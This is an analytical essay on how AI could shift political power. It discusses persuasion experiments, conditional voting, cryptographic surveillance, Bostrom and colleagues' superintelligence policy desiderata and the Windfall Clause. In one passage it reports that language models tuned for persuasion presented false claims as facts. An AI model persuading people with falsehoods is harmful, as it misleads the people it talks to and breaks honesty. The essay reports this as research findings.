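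Trust is a separate problem. In an experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged statements with advice from an AI model. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the model alone scored 0.90 and the people with its advice scored 0.76, so they would have done better by copying its answers. A dictator could avoid this loss of accuracy by letting the model decide, but would then have to trust it to decide the fate of generals and ministers.

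### Persuasion

If a government can change what people want, it has less need to watch or threaten them. Dafoe worried about "scalable and effective" persuasion, and large experiments have since tested how well language models persuade people.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model moved opinion by almost 12 percentage points compared with a control group. For conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

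The results support the general worry about persuasion but give little support to the specific fear of messages tailored to each person. Giving a model information about the participant made it only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Filling the conversation with facts and apparent evidence worked better. Models became less accurate as researchers made them more persuasive, so some of the claims they presented as facts were false.

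The largest models were not decisively more persuasive either. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to about 9 points by selecting the most promising of several possible replies at each turn. This made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model, so a government's opponents could probably afford a persuasive model too.

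A government, though, can also block its opponents' chatbots and put its own into schools, phones and public services. If it controls the only chatbot, no opposing arguments offset its own, as they partly would in an open debate. But people who suspect manipulation may stop believing anything official, and Carrozza and colleagues think this loss of trust could encourage protest.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short conversation with a model would lead people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, it raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with talking to a model about a neutral topic.

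The versions of the model that changed the most opinions were different from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A ruler might therefore find it easier to mobilise loyal supporters than to convert opponents. An opposition could use the same method to mobilise its own sympathisers.

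Neither set of experiments resembles life under a dictatorship. The researchers paid people to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues thought it might be hard to hold anyone's attention for so long outside a paid survey. Signing a petition in Britain is also easy and safe. The experiments show that language models persuade people who are willing to listen, but we don't know whether the models could make a population accept a government it hates.

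### Advisors and conditional votes

An AI advisor could read a 300-page budget, explain what it means for one family and list questions to put to a candidate. Dafoe thought this would let people take part in politics with better information and less effort. Lobbyists and party officials, who now benefit from knowing more than the public, would lose some of their advantage. But he expected good advisors to arrive late, because they might require something close to general AI, and by then a government could have had its surveillance system for years.

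The delay now looks less serious for simple kinds of advice, since the models in the 2025 persuasion experiments could already discuss hundreds of political issues. But the experimenters had instructed those models to persuade people, and the models did so. The same software can give advice or spread propaganda, so citizens gain only if it serves their interests. A government could prevent that gain by banning independent AI advisors or by offering a free one of its own.

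Collective action can fail even when many people want the same thing, because each doubts that the others will act. Dafoe suggested that AI could search social media for people who share a neglected political position and help them form a coalition, or translate between groups that speak different languages. He gave the example of an American who would vote for a third-party candidate only if 40% of the other voters agreed to do the same.

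In a hypothetical election with 1,000 voters, the candidate with the most votes wins. Of these voters, 420 prefer the third candidate but usually vote for one of the two main parties to avoid wasting their vote. Each of them now makes a conditional promise through a shared system. For any one of them, 419 of the other 999 voters have made the promise. That is almost 42%, so the condition holds and all 420 vote for the third candidate. If the other 580 split 300 to 280, the third candidate wins.

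If only 390 people had made the promise, each would have seen fewer than 39% of the others agreeing, so nobody would have had to switch or wasted a vote. The method benefits large but scattered groups. It could also work for a protest that people will join only if 10,000 others do.

Counting promises takes little intelligence, so AI would be more useful for finding the people and handling more complicated conditions, such as a promise to switch only if a candidate drops a particular policy. In a secret ballot, nobody can check whether people kept their word, and opponents could wreck the scheme with false promises. A worse problem under a repressive government is that the secret police would want the list of people who are ready to protest.

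### Surveillance that protects privacy

Cryptography might allow a system to count such promises without revealing who made them. GovAI's Ben Garfinkel applied the same idea to surveillance in a 2018 talk. He warned that governments might use growing amounts of data to become more authoritarian, but might also fail to notice a small group preparing a pathogen or some other cheap weapon of mass killing. People usually assume that protecting against one danger means accepting more of the other.

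Garfinkel compared the alternative to a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb also sees the owner's medicine and letters. If the officer uses a perfectly accurate dog instead, no one learns anything except whether there is a bomb. The owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked, which makes it harder for the officer to lie about the reason for a search.

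Secure multiparty computation can do something similar with data. It lets several organisations answer a question that depends on all their private records. They run a joint calculation on protected versions of the records, which reveals only the answer.

In one of Garfinkel's examples, the police want to find someone who robbed three banks. The traditional method is to collect the records of every phone near each bank, which may cover tens of thousands of people, and look for a number that appears in all three sets. With a protocol from 2014, the police would receive only the names in all three sets, perhaps one or two people. He also believed that Estonia had used a related method to find tax fraud by comparing companies' accounts without the authorities seeing them.

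Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A police force could use one to show that it had followed a publicly approved search procedure while keeping the details secret from criminals. Garfinkel thought software had further advantages over human analysts, because auditors can inspect its code and measure how often it is wrong. Software also lacks the personal motives that had led some staff at America's National Security Agency to spy on former partners, which happened often enough that staff had a word for it.

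These cryptographic methods could reduce what an honest government learns about innocent people, so Dafoe hoped that such surveillance might even reinforce liberalism and democracy. But the methods limit what a search reveals without limiting what the police can search for. The calculation that finds a phone near three banks can also find one near three protests, without exposing anyone who stayed at home. Someone outside the police therefore has to decide which searches they may run, and cryptography does little to constrain a ruler who can overrule that person.

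## How the superintelligence policy paper treats the distribution of power

Dafoe's agenda dealt with power through particular technologies. In the policy paper, Bostrom and colleagues started instead from the problem that people disagree about how to share wealth and power, and will probably still disagree when superintelligence arrives. They wanted to offer advice that a socialist, a libertarian and a company director could all use without first settling their differences.

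### The vector field method

Bostrom and colleagues asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's moral and political views, whatever those views are now. They did not argue that one theory is correct and work out what it implies, nor did they assume different theories in turn, without defending them, to see what follows from each.

Suppose someone thinks governments today should give a goal, such as economic equality, a weight of X. Under the special circumstances that superintelligence would create, Y, that person should give the goal a weight of f_Y(X), where f_Y is a rule that turns the old weight into a new one. The method is named after the vector field in mathematics, which has an arrow at every point, like the wind arrows on a weather map. Here each point is a political view, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that view should move.

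Suppose three people rate the importance of preventing extreme concentrations of power at 2, 5 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. If Y gives each of them a reason to add 2, their ratings become 4, 7 and 9. They disagree as much as before, but an adviser can now tell all three to take the goal more seriously. If the rule multiplied each rating by 1.4 instead of adding 2, the results would be 2.8, 7 and 9.8, and a rating of 0 would stay at 0. The rule can also change what the goal means, because some kinds of inequality may stop mattering while others become more important.

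The method fails if f has no common pattern. If the three people's weights should move from 2 to 6, stay at 5, and move from 7 to 1, no simple rule connects the old weights with the new ones, and f becomes "nothing more than a lookup table". Bostrom and colleagues accepted that analysts would then have to return to examining one theory at a time.

A simple rule isn't quite enough either. If Y moved everybody halfway towards 5, the new weights would be 3.5, 5 and 6. The person who started below 5 should then care more about concentrated power and the person who started above 5 should care less, so there is no shared direction to recommend.

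Ben Pace summarised the paper for LessWrong in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. He took the remark about the lookup table to mean that facts matter separately from values, and found it funny that this needed writing down. A commenter replied with a stronger condition, that facts have to matter to different people in a shared way. Someone who cares mostly about material consumption and someone who cares mostly about dignity and relationships may draw almost unrelated conclusions from the same fact.

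The commenter's condition is right, but it's harder to meet for power than for most goals. A libertarian worried about concentrated power may be thinking of a state that taxes heavily, while a socialist may be thinking of the few people who own the machines. Both could add 2 to the weight they give the problem and still support opposite policies.

Bostrom and colleagues also left out policies that nobody would want everyone to follow. If superintelligence gave two countries stronger reasons to harm each other, "put greater emphasis on attacking each other" would fit each country's incentives, but neither would welcome it as a general policy. The same test rules out a race for supremacy, even though every country would have more reason to try to be first if the winner could dominate the others. The paper's recommendations are therefore things that nearly everyone could want, and a poor guide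 to what governments will do.

### Concentration and permutation

Bostrom and colleagues called each recommendation a desideratum, a property that policy should have more of, whatever else one values. They derived the one that bears most directly on power by distinguishing two ways a machine intelligence revolution might change the distribution of wealth and influence. Concentration makes income or influence more unequal. Permutation makes future wealth and influence less correlated with present wealth and influence, and in the extreme case the correlation is zero or even negative.

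Either can happen without the other. In the table, four people share 100 units of wealth.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Concentration only | 85 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Permutation only | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

A ruling family that tightens its grip on a country concentrates power without much permutation. If an unknown colonel overthrows the family and rules in the same way, the permutation is large because power has changed hands, but power is not much more concentrated than before.

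Capital income is distributed less equally than wage income, so income should become more concentrated as machines replace workers. Suppose a rich minority earns half of all wages and 90% of all income from capital. If wages make up 60% of a country's income, the minority gets 66% of the total. If AI reduces the wage share to 5%, the minority gets 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues added in a note that the same change could reduce permutation once the transition is over. Parents can pass on shares to their children more easily than talent, and people who live much longer because of medical advances could keep their shares themselves. A very stable hierarchy might then follow the period of upheaval.

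First-mover advantages could have a larger effect. If the first superintelligence confers a decisive strategic advantage, its holder could determine the whole future. The permutation would be very small if the winner were today's most powerful government, but large if it were a company with 200 employees, which would overtake everyone.

Economic churn mostly causes permutation, a change in who holds wealth. Fast technological change rewards people who happen to own the right things and ruins others whose skills or businesses lose their value. The rich could try to protect themselves by owning a little of everything, but Bostrom and colleagues gave several reasons this might not work. Outsiders can't buy shares in a startup that keeps its existence secret. A country that depends on one industry can't quickly switch to another, and by the time investors notice a new kind of asset, much of its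 growth may be over.

Even perfect diversification might not keep someone at the top. Suppose a family spreads $1 billion across the whole economy and triples its money, while 1,000 gamblers each stake $10 million on a different risky company. If 999 lose everything and one multiplies the stake by 1,000, that gambler has $10 billion and the family has $3 billion.

The last mechanism on Bostrom and colleagues' list is automated security, which lets a regime rule with fewer supporters. They offered the list as illustration and admitted that they couldn't fully justify the claim that such shifts are more likely than in ordinary times. They also didn't consider how the mechanisms might interact. For example, churn could break up a concentration of wealth if upstarts kept displacing the leaders, and a decisive strategic advantage would probably end churn.

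### Continuity and today's inequalities

Bostrom and colleagues derived the desideratum of continuity from these possibilities. A good path to superintelligence would keep enough order for people to make and rely on agreements, including ones about social safety nets. It would also prevent concentration and permutation from being "unnecessarily large".

The derivation makes continuity desirable only to the extent that someone dislikes such shifts, perhaps because of a moral theory or because they expect to be among the losers. Someone who has no moral objection and expects to win gets no reason from it to want continuity. In the method's terms, f may raise the weight on continuity for most people but leave it unchanged, or lower it, for the person most likely to become a dictator.

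The word "unnecessarily" weakens the desideratum further, because Bostrom and colleagues didn't say what might make concentration necessary or who would judge. They couldn't have opposed all concentration without contradicting themselves, since their desideratum of conditional stabilisation allows drastic central control if the alternative is catastrophe. But a government that wanted to seize control of every AI laboratory could easily say that an emergency required it. A stricter wording might have put the burden of proof on whoever gains the power.

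Pace summarised continuity as a reason for policies that sustain the existing "concentration and distribution of wealth and power". If he was right, continuity means asking the poor to help protect the position of the rich, and the subjects of a dictatorship to help protect the dictator's. Permutation does start from present holdings, so any limit on it favours those who already have something to lose.

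The definitions leave more room for reform than this suggests. Continuity permits a large reduction in inequality as long as people keep their places in the order. If the wealth of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev went from 40, 30, 20 and 10 to 28, 26, 24 and 22, it would be far less concentrated but still perfectly correlated with today's wealth. Continuity does count against full equality, because if everyone had 25, today's wealth would no longer predict tomorrow's.

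Bostrom and colleagues noted that the poor might have less to fear than the rich from permutation, a reshuffling of who holds wealth. In one kind of permutation, each person's expected wealth stays the same, as in a lottery where someone with more tickets can expect to win more. In another, people swap places at random, as if everyone drew a name from an urn and took over that person's possessions. If Ana had 40, Dev had 10 and two other people had 50 between them, this second kind would give each of the four an expected wealth of 25, which is 15 more than Dev started with and 15 less than Ana did.

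Their reply was that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to reduce inequality, and swapping a few poor people with a few rich ones wouldn't do that. They made this argument without counting the damage from social disruption, which might hurt the poor most. These are good answers to an egalitarian in a tolerable society, but less convincing to someone in a prison camp, who might reasonably accept a great deal of disorder for a chance that the guards lose power. Continuity is one desideratum among several, and others, such as a share of the benefits for everybody, favour people who have little. But continuity doesn't distinguish between legitimate and illegitimate holders of power, which is a serious gap in a principle about political change.

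### Power over one life or a chance of power over ten

Bostrom and colleagues also argued for spreading power widely in a way that doesn't depend on protecting what people already have. They adapted this argument from the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing their society's principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or luck. With superintelligence, part of this ignorance is real, since nobody is sure who will build it, when or where.

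The paper suggests that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten people and a 90% chance of having none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases. The preference makes sense if each additional life under a person's power adds less value than the one before.

The square root is a simple way to represent this. Power over one life is then worth √1, or 1. The gamble is worth 10% of √10, or about 0.32, so the certain option is worth roughly three times as much. The certain option is worth more under any concave utility function, meaning one that bends downward as power grows, and the choice of the square root affects only the size of the gap. On a graph, a concave function lies above the straight line joining its values at zero and ten lives, and the gamble's value is the point on that line at one life.

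The result depends on the odds being fair. Someone who expects to win might have a 50% chance of power over ten lives. The gamble is then worth half of √10, or about 1.58, which is more than the certain option. The table gives the chance of winning above which the gamble is better, for ten lives and for a world of 8 billion people.

| Value of power over x lives | Ten lives | 8 billion lives |
|---|---|---|
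| x | 10% | 1 in 8 billion |
| √x | 32% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| log(1 + x), natural logarithm | 29% | 3% |
| x/(1 + x) | 55% | 50% |

A company that gave itself a 20% chance of controlling the world would refuse the gamble only under the last of these assumptions, that the value of power has a maximum and controlling one's own life already provides half of it. The argument therefore gives a likely winner a reason to refuse only if that person gets very little from ruling others. Bostrom and colleagues made their claim about typical individuals, but the people who come to run governments and large companies may not be typical.

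A likely winner still has reasons for caution. The AI might be misaligned and leave nobody in control, and a bid for supremacy could start a war. Both risks lower the true chance of success, which is a reason to check the odds, but a sufficiently confident leader may ignore them.

The veil argument works best as a case for making a deal early. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a prize of 100, and each values wealth by its square root. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 5. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 30, this rises to about 6.9, so both should sign. If they wait and one country's chance rises to 90%, its expected utility is 9 without the deal and about 8.1 with it, so it would refuse. It might still promise to give the loser 1, which would raise its expected utility to 9.05.

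Someone also has to enforce the winner's promise to pay, so continuity matters because courts and treaties must survive the transition. A commenter on Pace's notes doubted that enforcement would work, arguing that the threat of prison won't deter AI developers who expect either an immortal utopia or human extinction within five years. Once superintelligence exists, the commenter added, governments may matter only if somebody has programmed it to care about them. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would be even harder to hold to a contract.

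Bostrom and colleagues thought that individuals should keep some guaranteed power, perhaps through inalienable rights, and pointed to wide international agreement on human rights. However, they noted that China has not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and that the United States has not ratified its counterpart on economic and social rights. Dafoe thought the conduct of these two governments would matter most for AI.

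### Consent, participation and copied voters

Power can also change hands with everyone's apparent agreement. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any person or group into almost any position or deal, unless its targets had similarly powerful AI to help them. Consent often distinguishes a treaty from a conquest, but if a machine can obtain consent to anything, consent no longer shows that a deal is acceptable.

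A president with such a system could persuade voters to abolish term limits in a referendum that observers would find was honestly counted. The models in the British persuasion experiments fell far short of this. But persuading only some voters can decide a close referendum, so consent could become unreliable well before a super-persuader exists.

Bostrom and colleagues compared the protection people might need with existing safeguards for children and for adults with cognitive impairments. They suggested that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI advisor or an "AI guardian" had approved the deal. This would help against a fraudulent company, but much less against a government that licenses the guardians. People who need a machine's approval to make valid decisions have also already given up a good deal of power.

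The paper suggests that the case for political participation may need re-examination. Participation can bring more information into decisions and ensure that they reflect many people's interests, and it may also be good in itself. A superintelligence might know everything that voters could tell it and predict what they want without asking, which would leave only the last justification. People might even come to see voting as "quaint and perverse" if it only made the results worse.

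In a note, Bostrom and colleagues added that participation can make people accept decisions as legitimate. They stressed that they weren't making a specific claim about participation and wanted only to show that familiar norms would need re-examining. They thought some norms might have to be abandoned and others would need stronger protection than they have today.

None of these four justifications is about removing bad rulers. A dictator could use a machine to learn exactly what citizens want and still ignore them. Elections give rulers a reason to act on that knowledge, because they can lose office if they don't. Bostrom and colleagues listed accountability among the principles at risk but didn't discuss it. Dafoe feared in the agenda that the public would lose influence to leaders. If he is right, the ability to dismiss a government becomes more valuable as governments acquire better machines.

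Elections could also fail if digital minds get the vote. Suppose a country has 1,000 human voters and gives 10 digital persons equal rights. If each digital voter copies itself once a day, there are 1,280 of them after a week, and they outvote the humans. The copies may all share the original's political preferences, so whoever can afford the most computing power can win.

Bostrom and colleagues saw three options, all unpleasant, for a society in which minds can be copied. It could deny the vote to some persons who are like humans in every relevant way, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to those willing to pay for copies. One version of the first option would make votes hereditary, so that a voter who creates a copy has to split one vote with it. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed giving more votes to minds that run on faster computers. This would stop people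 from gaining influence by making many slow, cheap copies, but it would favour minds rich enough to run fast.

### What changed between 2016 and 2018

The December 2016 working paper did not mention a vector field in its title or abstract. Pace looked at both versions and found only a light allusion to the idea in the first. He wondered whether readers had kept trying to fit the paper into ordinary arguments about values, and whether the new label was a response to those readers.

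Bostrom and colleagues also changed their tone, writing in the 2016 abstract that superintelligence could plausibly arrive "in the coming decades or century" but calling it a "speculative prospect" by 2018.

On power, the 2016 and 2018 versions of the paper differ mainly on how decisions should be made. According to Pace, the 2016 version had a section called "Mode" with one desideratum, "Responsibility and wisdom". In 2018 the section became "Process" and had three, covering wisdom and technical understanding, speed and decisiveness, and adaptability. The discussion of consent and participation supports adaptability, so much of it was probably new. Pace listed no changes to the passages on concentration and continuity, though he had not compared the versions section by section.

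The word "responsibility" disappeared from the headings, and some of the space went to the need for speed. Bostrom and colleagues now wanted governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements much faster than countries can negotiate a treaty. This is understandable if events move very fast, but a would-be dictator would want the same powers, because slow procedures give courts and opponents time to react. Bostrom and colleagues offered slowing AI development as an alternative, which would preserve more of those procedures, but didn't say which they preferred.

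### Doubts about the paper's purpose

Pace wasn't sure what the paper was for. Bostrom and his co-authors kept saying that their list was incomplete, but they didn't say how complete they thought it was, or why it was useful to publish it so early. Pace guessed that Bostrom was starting a policy group led by Dafoe and had written down the obvious policy implications of *Superintelligence*.

The dates fit this guess. In the same annual review that announced the working paper, the Future of Humanity Institute said it was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top American university, very probably Dafoe. Bostrom and colleagues also stated a modest aim in the 2016 abstract, "to initiate discussion". A first list for a new research group can be incomplete as long as somebody follows it up.

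Pace found the recommendations reasonable and simple, and meant this as praise. But he thought the parts on allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution, including the Industrial Revolution. His point is fair for capital income and churn, since factory owners also grew rich while weavers lost their living. It's less fair for first-mover advantage and automated security, which had no real equivalent then.

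The philosopher John Symons (2025) made a different complaint in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, where he reviewed the volume that contains the final chapter. He wrote that parts of the argument arguably rely on over-optimistic predictions of an imminent singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world. The objection does not apply, because Bostrom and colleagues assumed only that superintelligence might arrive this century. AI has also advanced so quickly since Symons wrote in January 2025 that early arrival is now much easier to take seriously.

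Symons still defended the paper as a "philosophical fable". Early modern philosophers used an imaginary state of nature to think about real governments, and he thought superintelligence could similarly help clarify questions about resources and governance that people already face. For example, a rich country's duties to its poorer neighbours increase with its wealth, even if that wealth comes from ordinary economic growth.

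Symons's criticism of the whole volume is more damaging on the subject of power. He thought its most serious weakness was that it did not discuss in detail the problems AI was already causing, including its effects on the relationship between individuals and governments or companies. Bostrom and his co-authors wrote two sentences about automated security and surveillance, the mechanism closest to existing technology, and several pages about the rights and numbers of digital minds.

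## Magnanimity and a guaranteed share for everyone

Continuity protects order and limits upheaval, but it gives nothing to people who start with nothing. Two other desiderata from Bostrom and colleagues cover those people. Universal benefit means that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives, or whom its arrival could harm, gets some share of the gains. Epsilon-magnanimity means that values that take few resources to satisfy get at least a tiny share of a vast economy. Neither requires equality or gives anyone a say in how the world is run.

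### Compensation for a risk nobody chose

Bostrom and colleagues imagined a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence goes badly wrong, it could kill her along with everyone else, so its developers expose her to a risk she never accepted. Fairness therefore requires that she also share in the benefits if it goes well.

They generalised this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for bearing a risk as well as for actual harm. Compensation after the harm doesn't work if the victim is dead or the culprit has no money, and human extinction is the extreme case. The girl can collect compensation only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so somebody has to pay her in that case.

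Bostrom and colleagues argued for a "commensurate" share, but the desideratum requires only "some share", which could be much less. If the transition had a 10% chance of killing the girl and a 90% chance of going well, she would break even only if the benefit was worth at least a ninth of what she stood to lose. At a 50% risk, the benefit would have to be worth at least as much as the loss. A single payment of $10 would count as some share but be too small in both cases, and even a generous payment would not let her refuse the risk.

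They also warned against applying the principle too strictly. Inventors create benefits as well as risks for strangers, and usually can't charge for all the benefits. If inventors had to pay for every risk, they might give up experiments that would do more good than harm.

The principle is harder to apply to dictatorship than to extinction. After a takeover, the victims are alive and need compensation, but the dictator controls the money, so any compensation would depend on the dictator's generosity.

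### Why the first thousandth matters most

Mathematicians usually use epsilon to mean a very small positive number. Bostrom and colleagues compared a poor state with an extremely rich one. It makes little difference to the world whether the poor state spends 0.1% of its output on foreign aid or nothing. But if the rich state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, going from 0% to 0.1% would matter far more than going from 1% to 10%.

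Bostrom and colleagues concluded that in a world of great abundance, it matters most to minimise the chance that altruism is zero. A society with a 90% chance of giving away 10% of its wealth and a 10% chance of giving nothing would give, on average, 90 times as much as a society certain to give 0.1%. But if 0.1% is enough to end poverty, only the second society is certain to end it, so a cautious person should prefer the second.

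The same reasoning applies to values other than human welfare. A government that cares mostly about cheap meat and slightly about animals may allow factory farming while the country is poor, but will discourage it once the country is rich enough. A government that didn't care about animals at all would never discourage it, however rich the country became.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrated the abundance they had in mind with a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone. Paying this to 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion a year, nearly four times the world's 2017 output of $81 trillion. For the income to take up only 5% of output, the world economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 75 times its 2017 size. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises the 2017 output figure to $128 trillion and reduces the multiple to about 48.

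Either way, the economy has to double about six times. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about 210 years. Bostrom and colleagues cited Robin Hanson's argument that an economy run by emulated human brains might double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

Five per cent is not a very small share, though. Pace's *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* suggested that 0.00001% of output might be more than enough to provide the same income, but that figure assumes a far larger economy.

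| Share of output spent on the income | World output needed | Multiple of 2017 output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 quadrillion | 75 | 6 |
| 0.1% | $304 quadrillion | 3,750 | 12 |
| 0.00001% | $3 million quadrillion | 38 million | 25 |

The smallest share that would be enough therefore depends on how much the economy has grown. A ruler who gave away 0.1% after only six doublings would give each person $800 a year, which would transform the lives of the very poorest but wouldn't give anyone an excellent life.

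### One generous ruler would be enough

Bostrom and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting such a floor. Many people would prefer a future that has one, especially if their modest wishes go unmet today because money is short. Powerful people who are unsure which moral views are correct would be unwise to ignore a view that takes almost no resources to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues referred here to a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability of being true. Finally, some people want to be generous, or think they have a duty to be generous or at least "to not be a complete jerk".

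These are good reasons for people to agree on a guaranteed minimum share before anyone has overwhelming power, but they would do little to persuade someone who already has it. A ruler without rivals can ignore what others prefer. A fanatic has no moral doubts, and the appeal to generosity persuades only people who are already somewhat generous.

In a note, Bostrom and colleagues described two ways to bring about a magnanimous future. Many actors with different values could share power, each with some real influence, or a single "extremely empowered actor" could be magnanimous.

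That single actor could be a dictator. A dictator who ruled a $6 quadrillion world economy could spend 5% of it on an income for everyone and a little more on wildlife, cathedrals and other causes that nobody opposes. This would meet the standard of epsilon-magnanimity and, on a generous reading, universal benefit, even if cameras watched every street, the police jailed critics and nobody voted. Among the desiderata on allocation, only continuity's limit on concentration would count against the regime.

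Relying on one ruler is also risky. If any given actor has a 20% chance of caring about nobody else, there is a 20% chance that a single ruler would leave everyone else with nothing. If there are ten such actors, each rich enough to fund the guaranteed share alone, and their characters are independent, the chance that all ten are selfish is about 1 in 10 million.

However, rivals' choices are not independent, because competition could push all of them to cut help for strangers. This would be a case of the value erosion that Dafoe feared. A ruler with no competitors can be kind without losing ground to a rival, which is the best argument for a single ruler. But 20% may be too optimistic for the kind of people who seize such power.

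### What abundance can't buy

Economic growth increases wealth but not the number of votes in a parliament. A thousandth of a sufficiently rich economy may be enough to feed and house everyone, but someone who holds one of a parliament's 1,000 seats can't win a vote without allies, however rich the country becomes. Status is limited in the same way, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth.

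Bostrom and colleagues restricted epsilon-magnanimity to values that meet little objection apart from the resources they require. This leaves out the freedoms that a dictator has most reason to forbid, even when they require few resources. A free press needs few resources, for example, but a dictator would still object to it. The restriction therefore weakens a possible reply in defense of epsilon-magnanimity, that people need only a little power, over their own lives, and that a ruler could let them choose their jobs, partners and books while giving up almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues did want people to have such power, but they argued for it separately.

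The restriction is there because some values conflict no matter how much wealth is available. For example, one group may want nobody anywhere to insult its prophet, while another wants to publish the insults. Technology could end some conflicts. Bostrom and colleagues expected bioengineered meat to let people eat what they like without harming animals. Separate territories could settle other conflicts, as long as each group cares only about how its own members live.

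A ruler could also stop the payments. They take up such a small share of output that the ruler would gain little by stopping everybody's, which is a fair reason to expect them to continue for most people. But the ruler would lose nothing by stopping a single critic's payments, and if machines have taken the jobs, that critic has no other income. A guaranteed income that the government can cancel for individuals is therefore an easy and effective way to keep people quiet.

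The best defence of the desideratum is that it was only meant as a minimum. If a dictatorship becomes impossible to remove, billions of people will still be much better off comfortable than hungry. Powerful people might also accept a request for so little. But the recipients would be safer if they had a legal claim to the money before anyone became powerful enough to refuse.

### How the Windfall Clause works

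O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) designed such a claim in *The Windfall Clause*, a GovAI report whose co-authors include Dafoe, Flynn and Garfinkel. The report is the fullest practical development of the sharing idea. An AI company that signs the clause promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The report's rough threshold for a windfall is profits of 1% of gross world product.

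The donation works like a progressive income tax. Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total it gives about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

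Very few companies would owe anything today. In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, and Saudi Aramco was the only firm to reach the second bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the 1% payments to begin well before a windfall, partly so that a company would get used to paying and partly because a history of payment would make it harder to deny later that the promise was serious.

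The sums are still small next to the basic income that Bostrom and colleagues imagined. Shared equally among 7.6 billion people, $488 billion comes to about $64 each. A single signatory would need profits of about 16% of gross world product to provide 5% of it, and O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any company passing 10%.

They left open who would receive the money and sketched three possibilities. A panel of experts could pay for the most effective projects to improve human welfare, a trust could hold the money for every living person, or a fund could use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. They also proposed safeguards against corruption, such as appointing managers from different countries and requiring more than one of them to approve each grant.

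### Whether a company would sign and pay

A company's directors have to act in its interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed it. They compared it with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were a reasonable reward when Facebook granted them.

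To estimate the expected cost, they assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They multiplied each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay and arrived at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Dividing by 1.1 instead, which is more usual, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

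Signing costs a company little only while a windfall is unlikely. A company that expects to earn trillions has much more to lose by signing, and its directors would find the promise harder to defend in court. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that companies would probably become less willing to sign as a windfall became more likely, and called the project time-sensitive for this reason. The first companies to sign may therefore be those least likely to have to pay.

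O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company could still gain from signing the clause, which might help it recruit idealistic researchers, please its customers and reduce the risk that a government would seize its assets or tax it heavily. The company would start to benefit immediately, even if its payments never came due.

They believed American courts would enforce the promise, because those courts have traditionally favoured charities that rely on a pledge. Shareholders would generally have only three years from the signing to challenge it. A contract could close obvious loopholes by counting subsidiaries' profits and the proceeds from selling AI assets.

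Enforcement is least certain when the most money is at stake. A company that earns 2% of gross world product would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggested writing the contract under the law of a country with reliable courts, making the company pay the other side's lawyers, and giving the recipients any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. These measures all depend on the company obeying the court, so the clause would be worthless against a dictator who controls the courts.

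Governments could instead tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that taxes often have more democratic legitimacy, and were open to replacing the clause with a well-designed global tax. But a national tax mainly benefits the country that collects it. If the winning company were American, the girl in Azerbaijan would probably get nothing from the American treasury, whereas the clause could include her.

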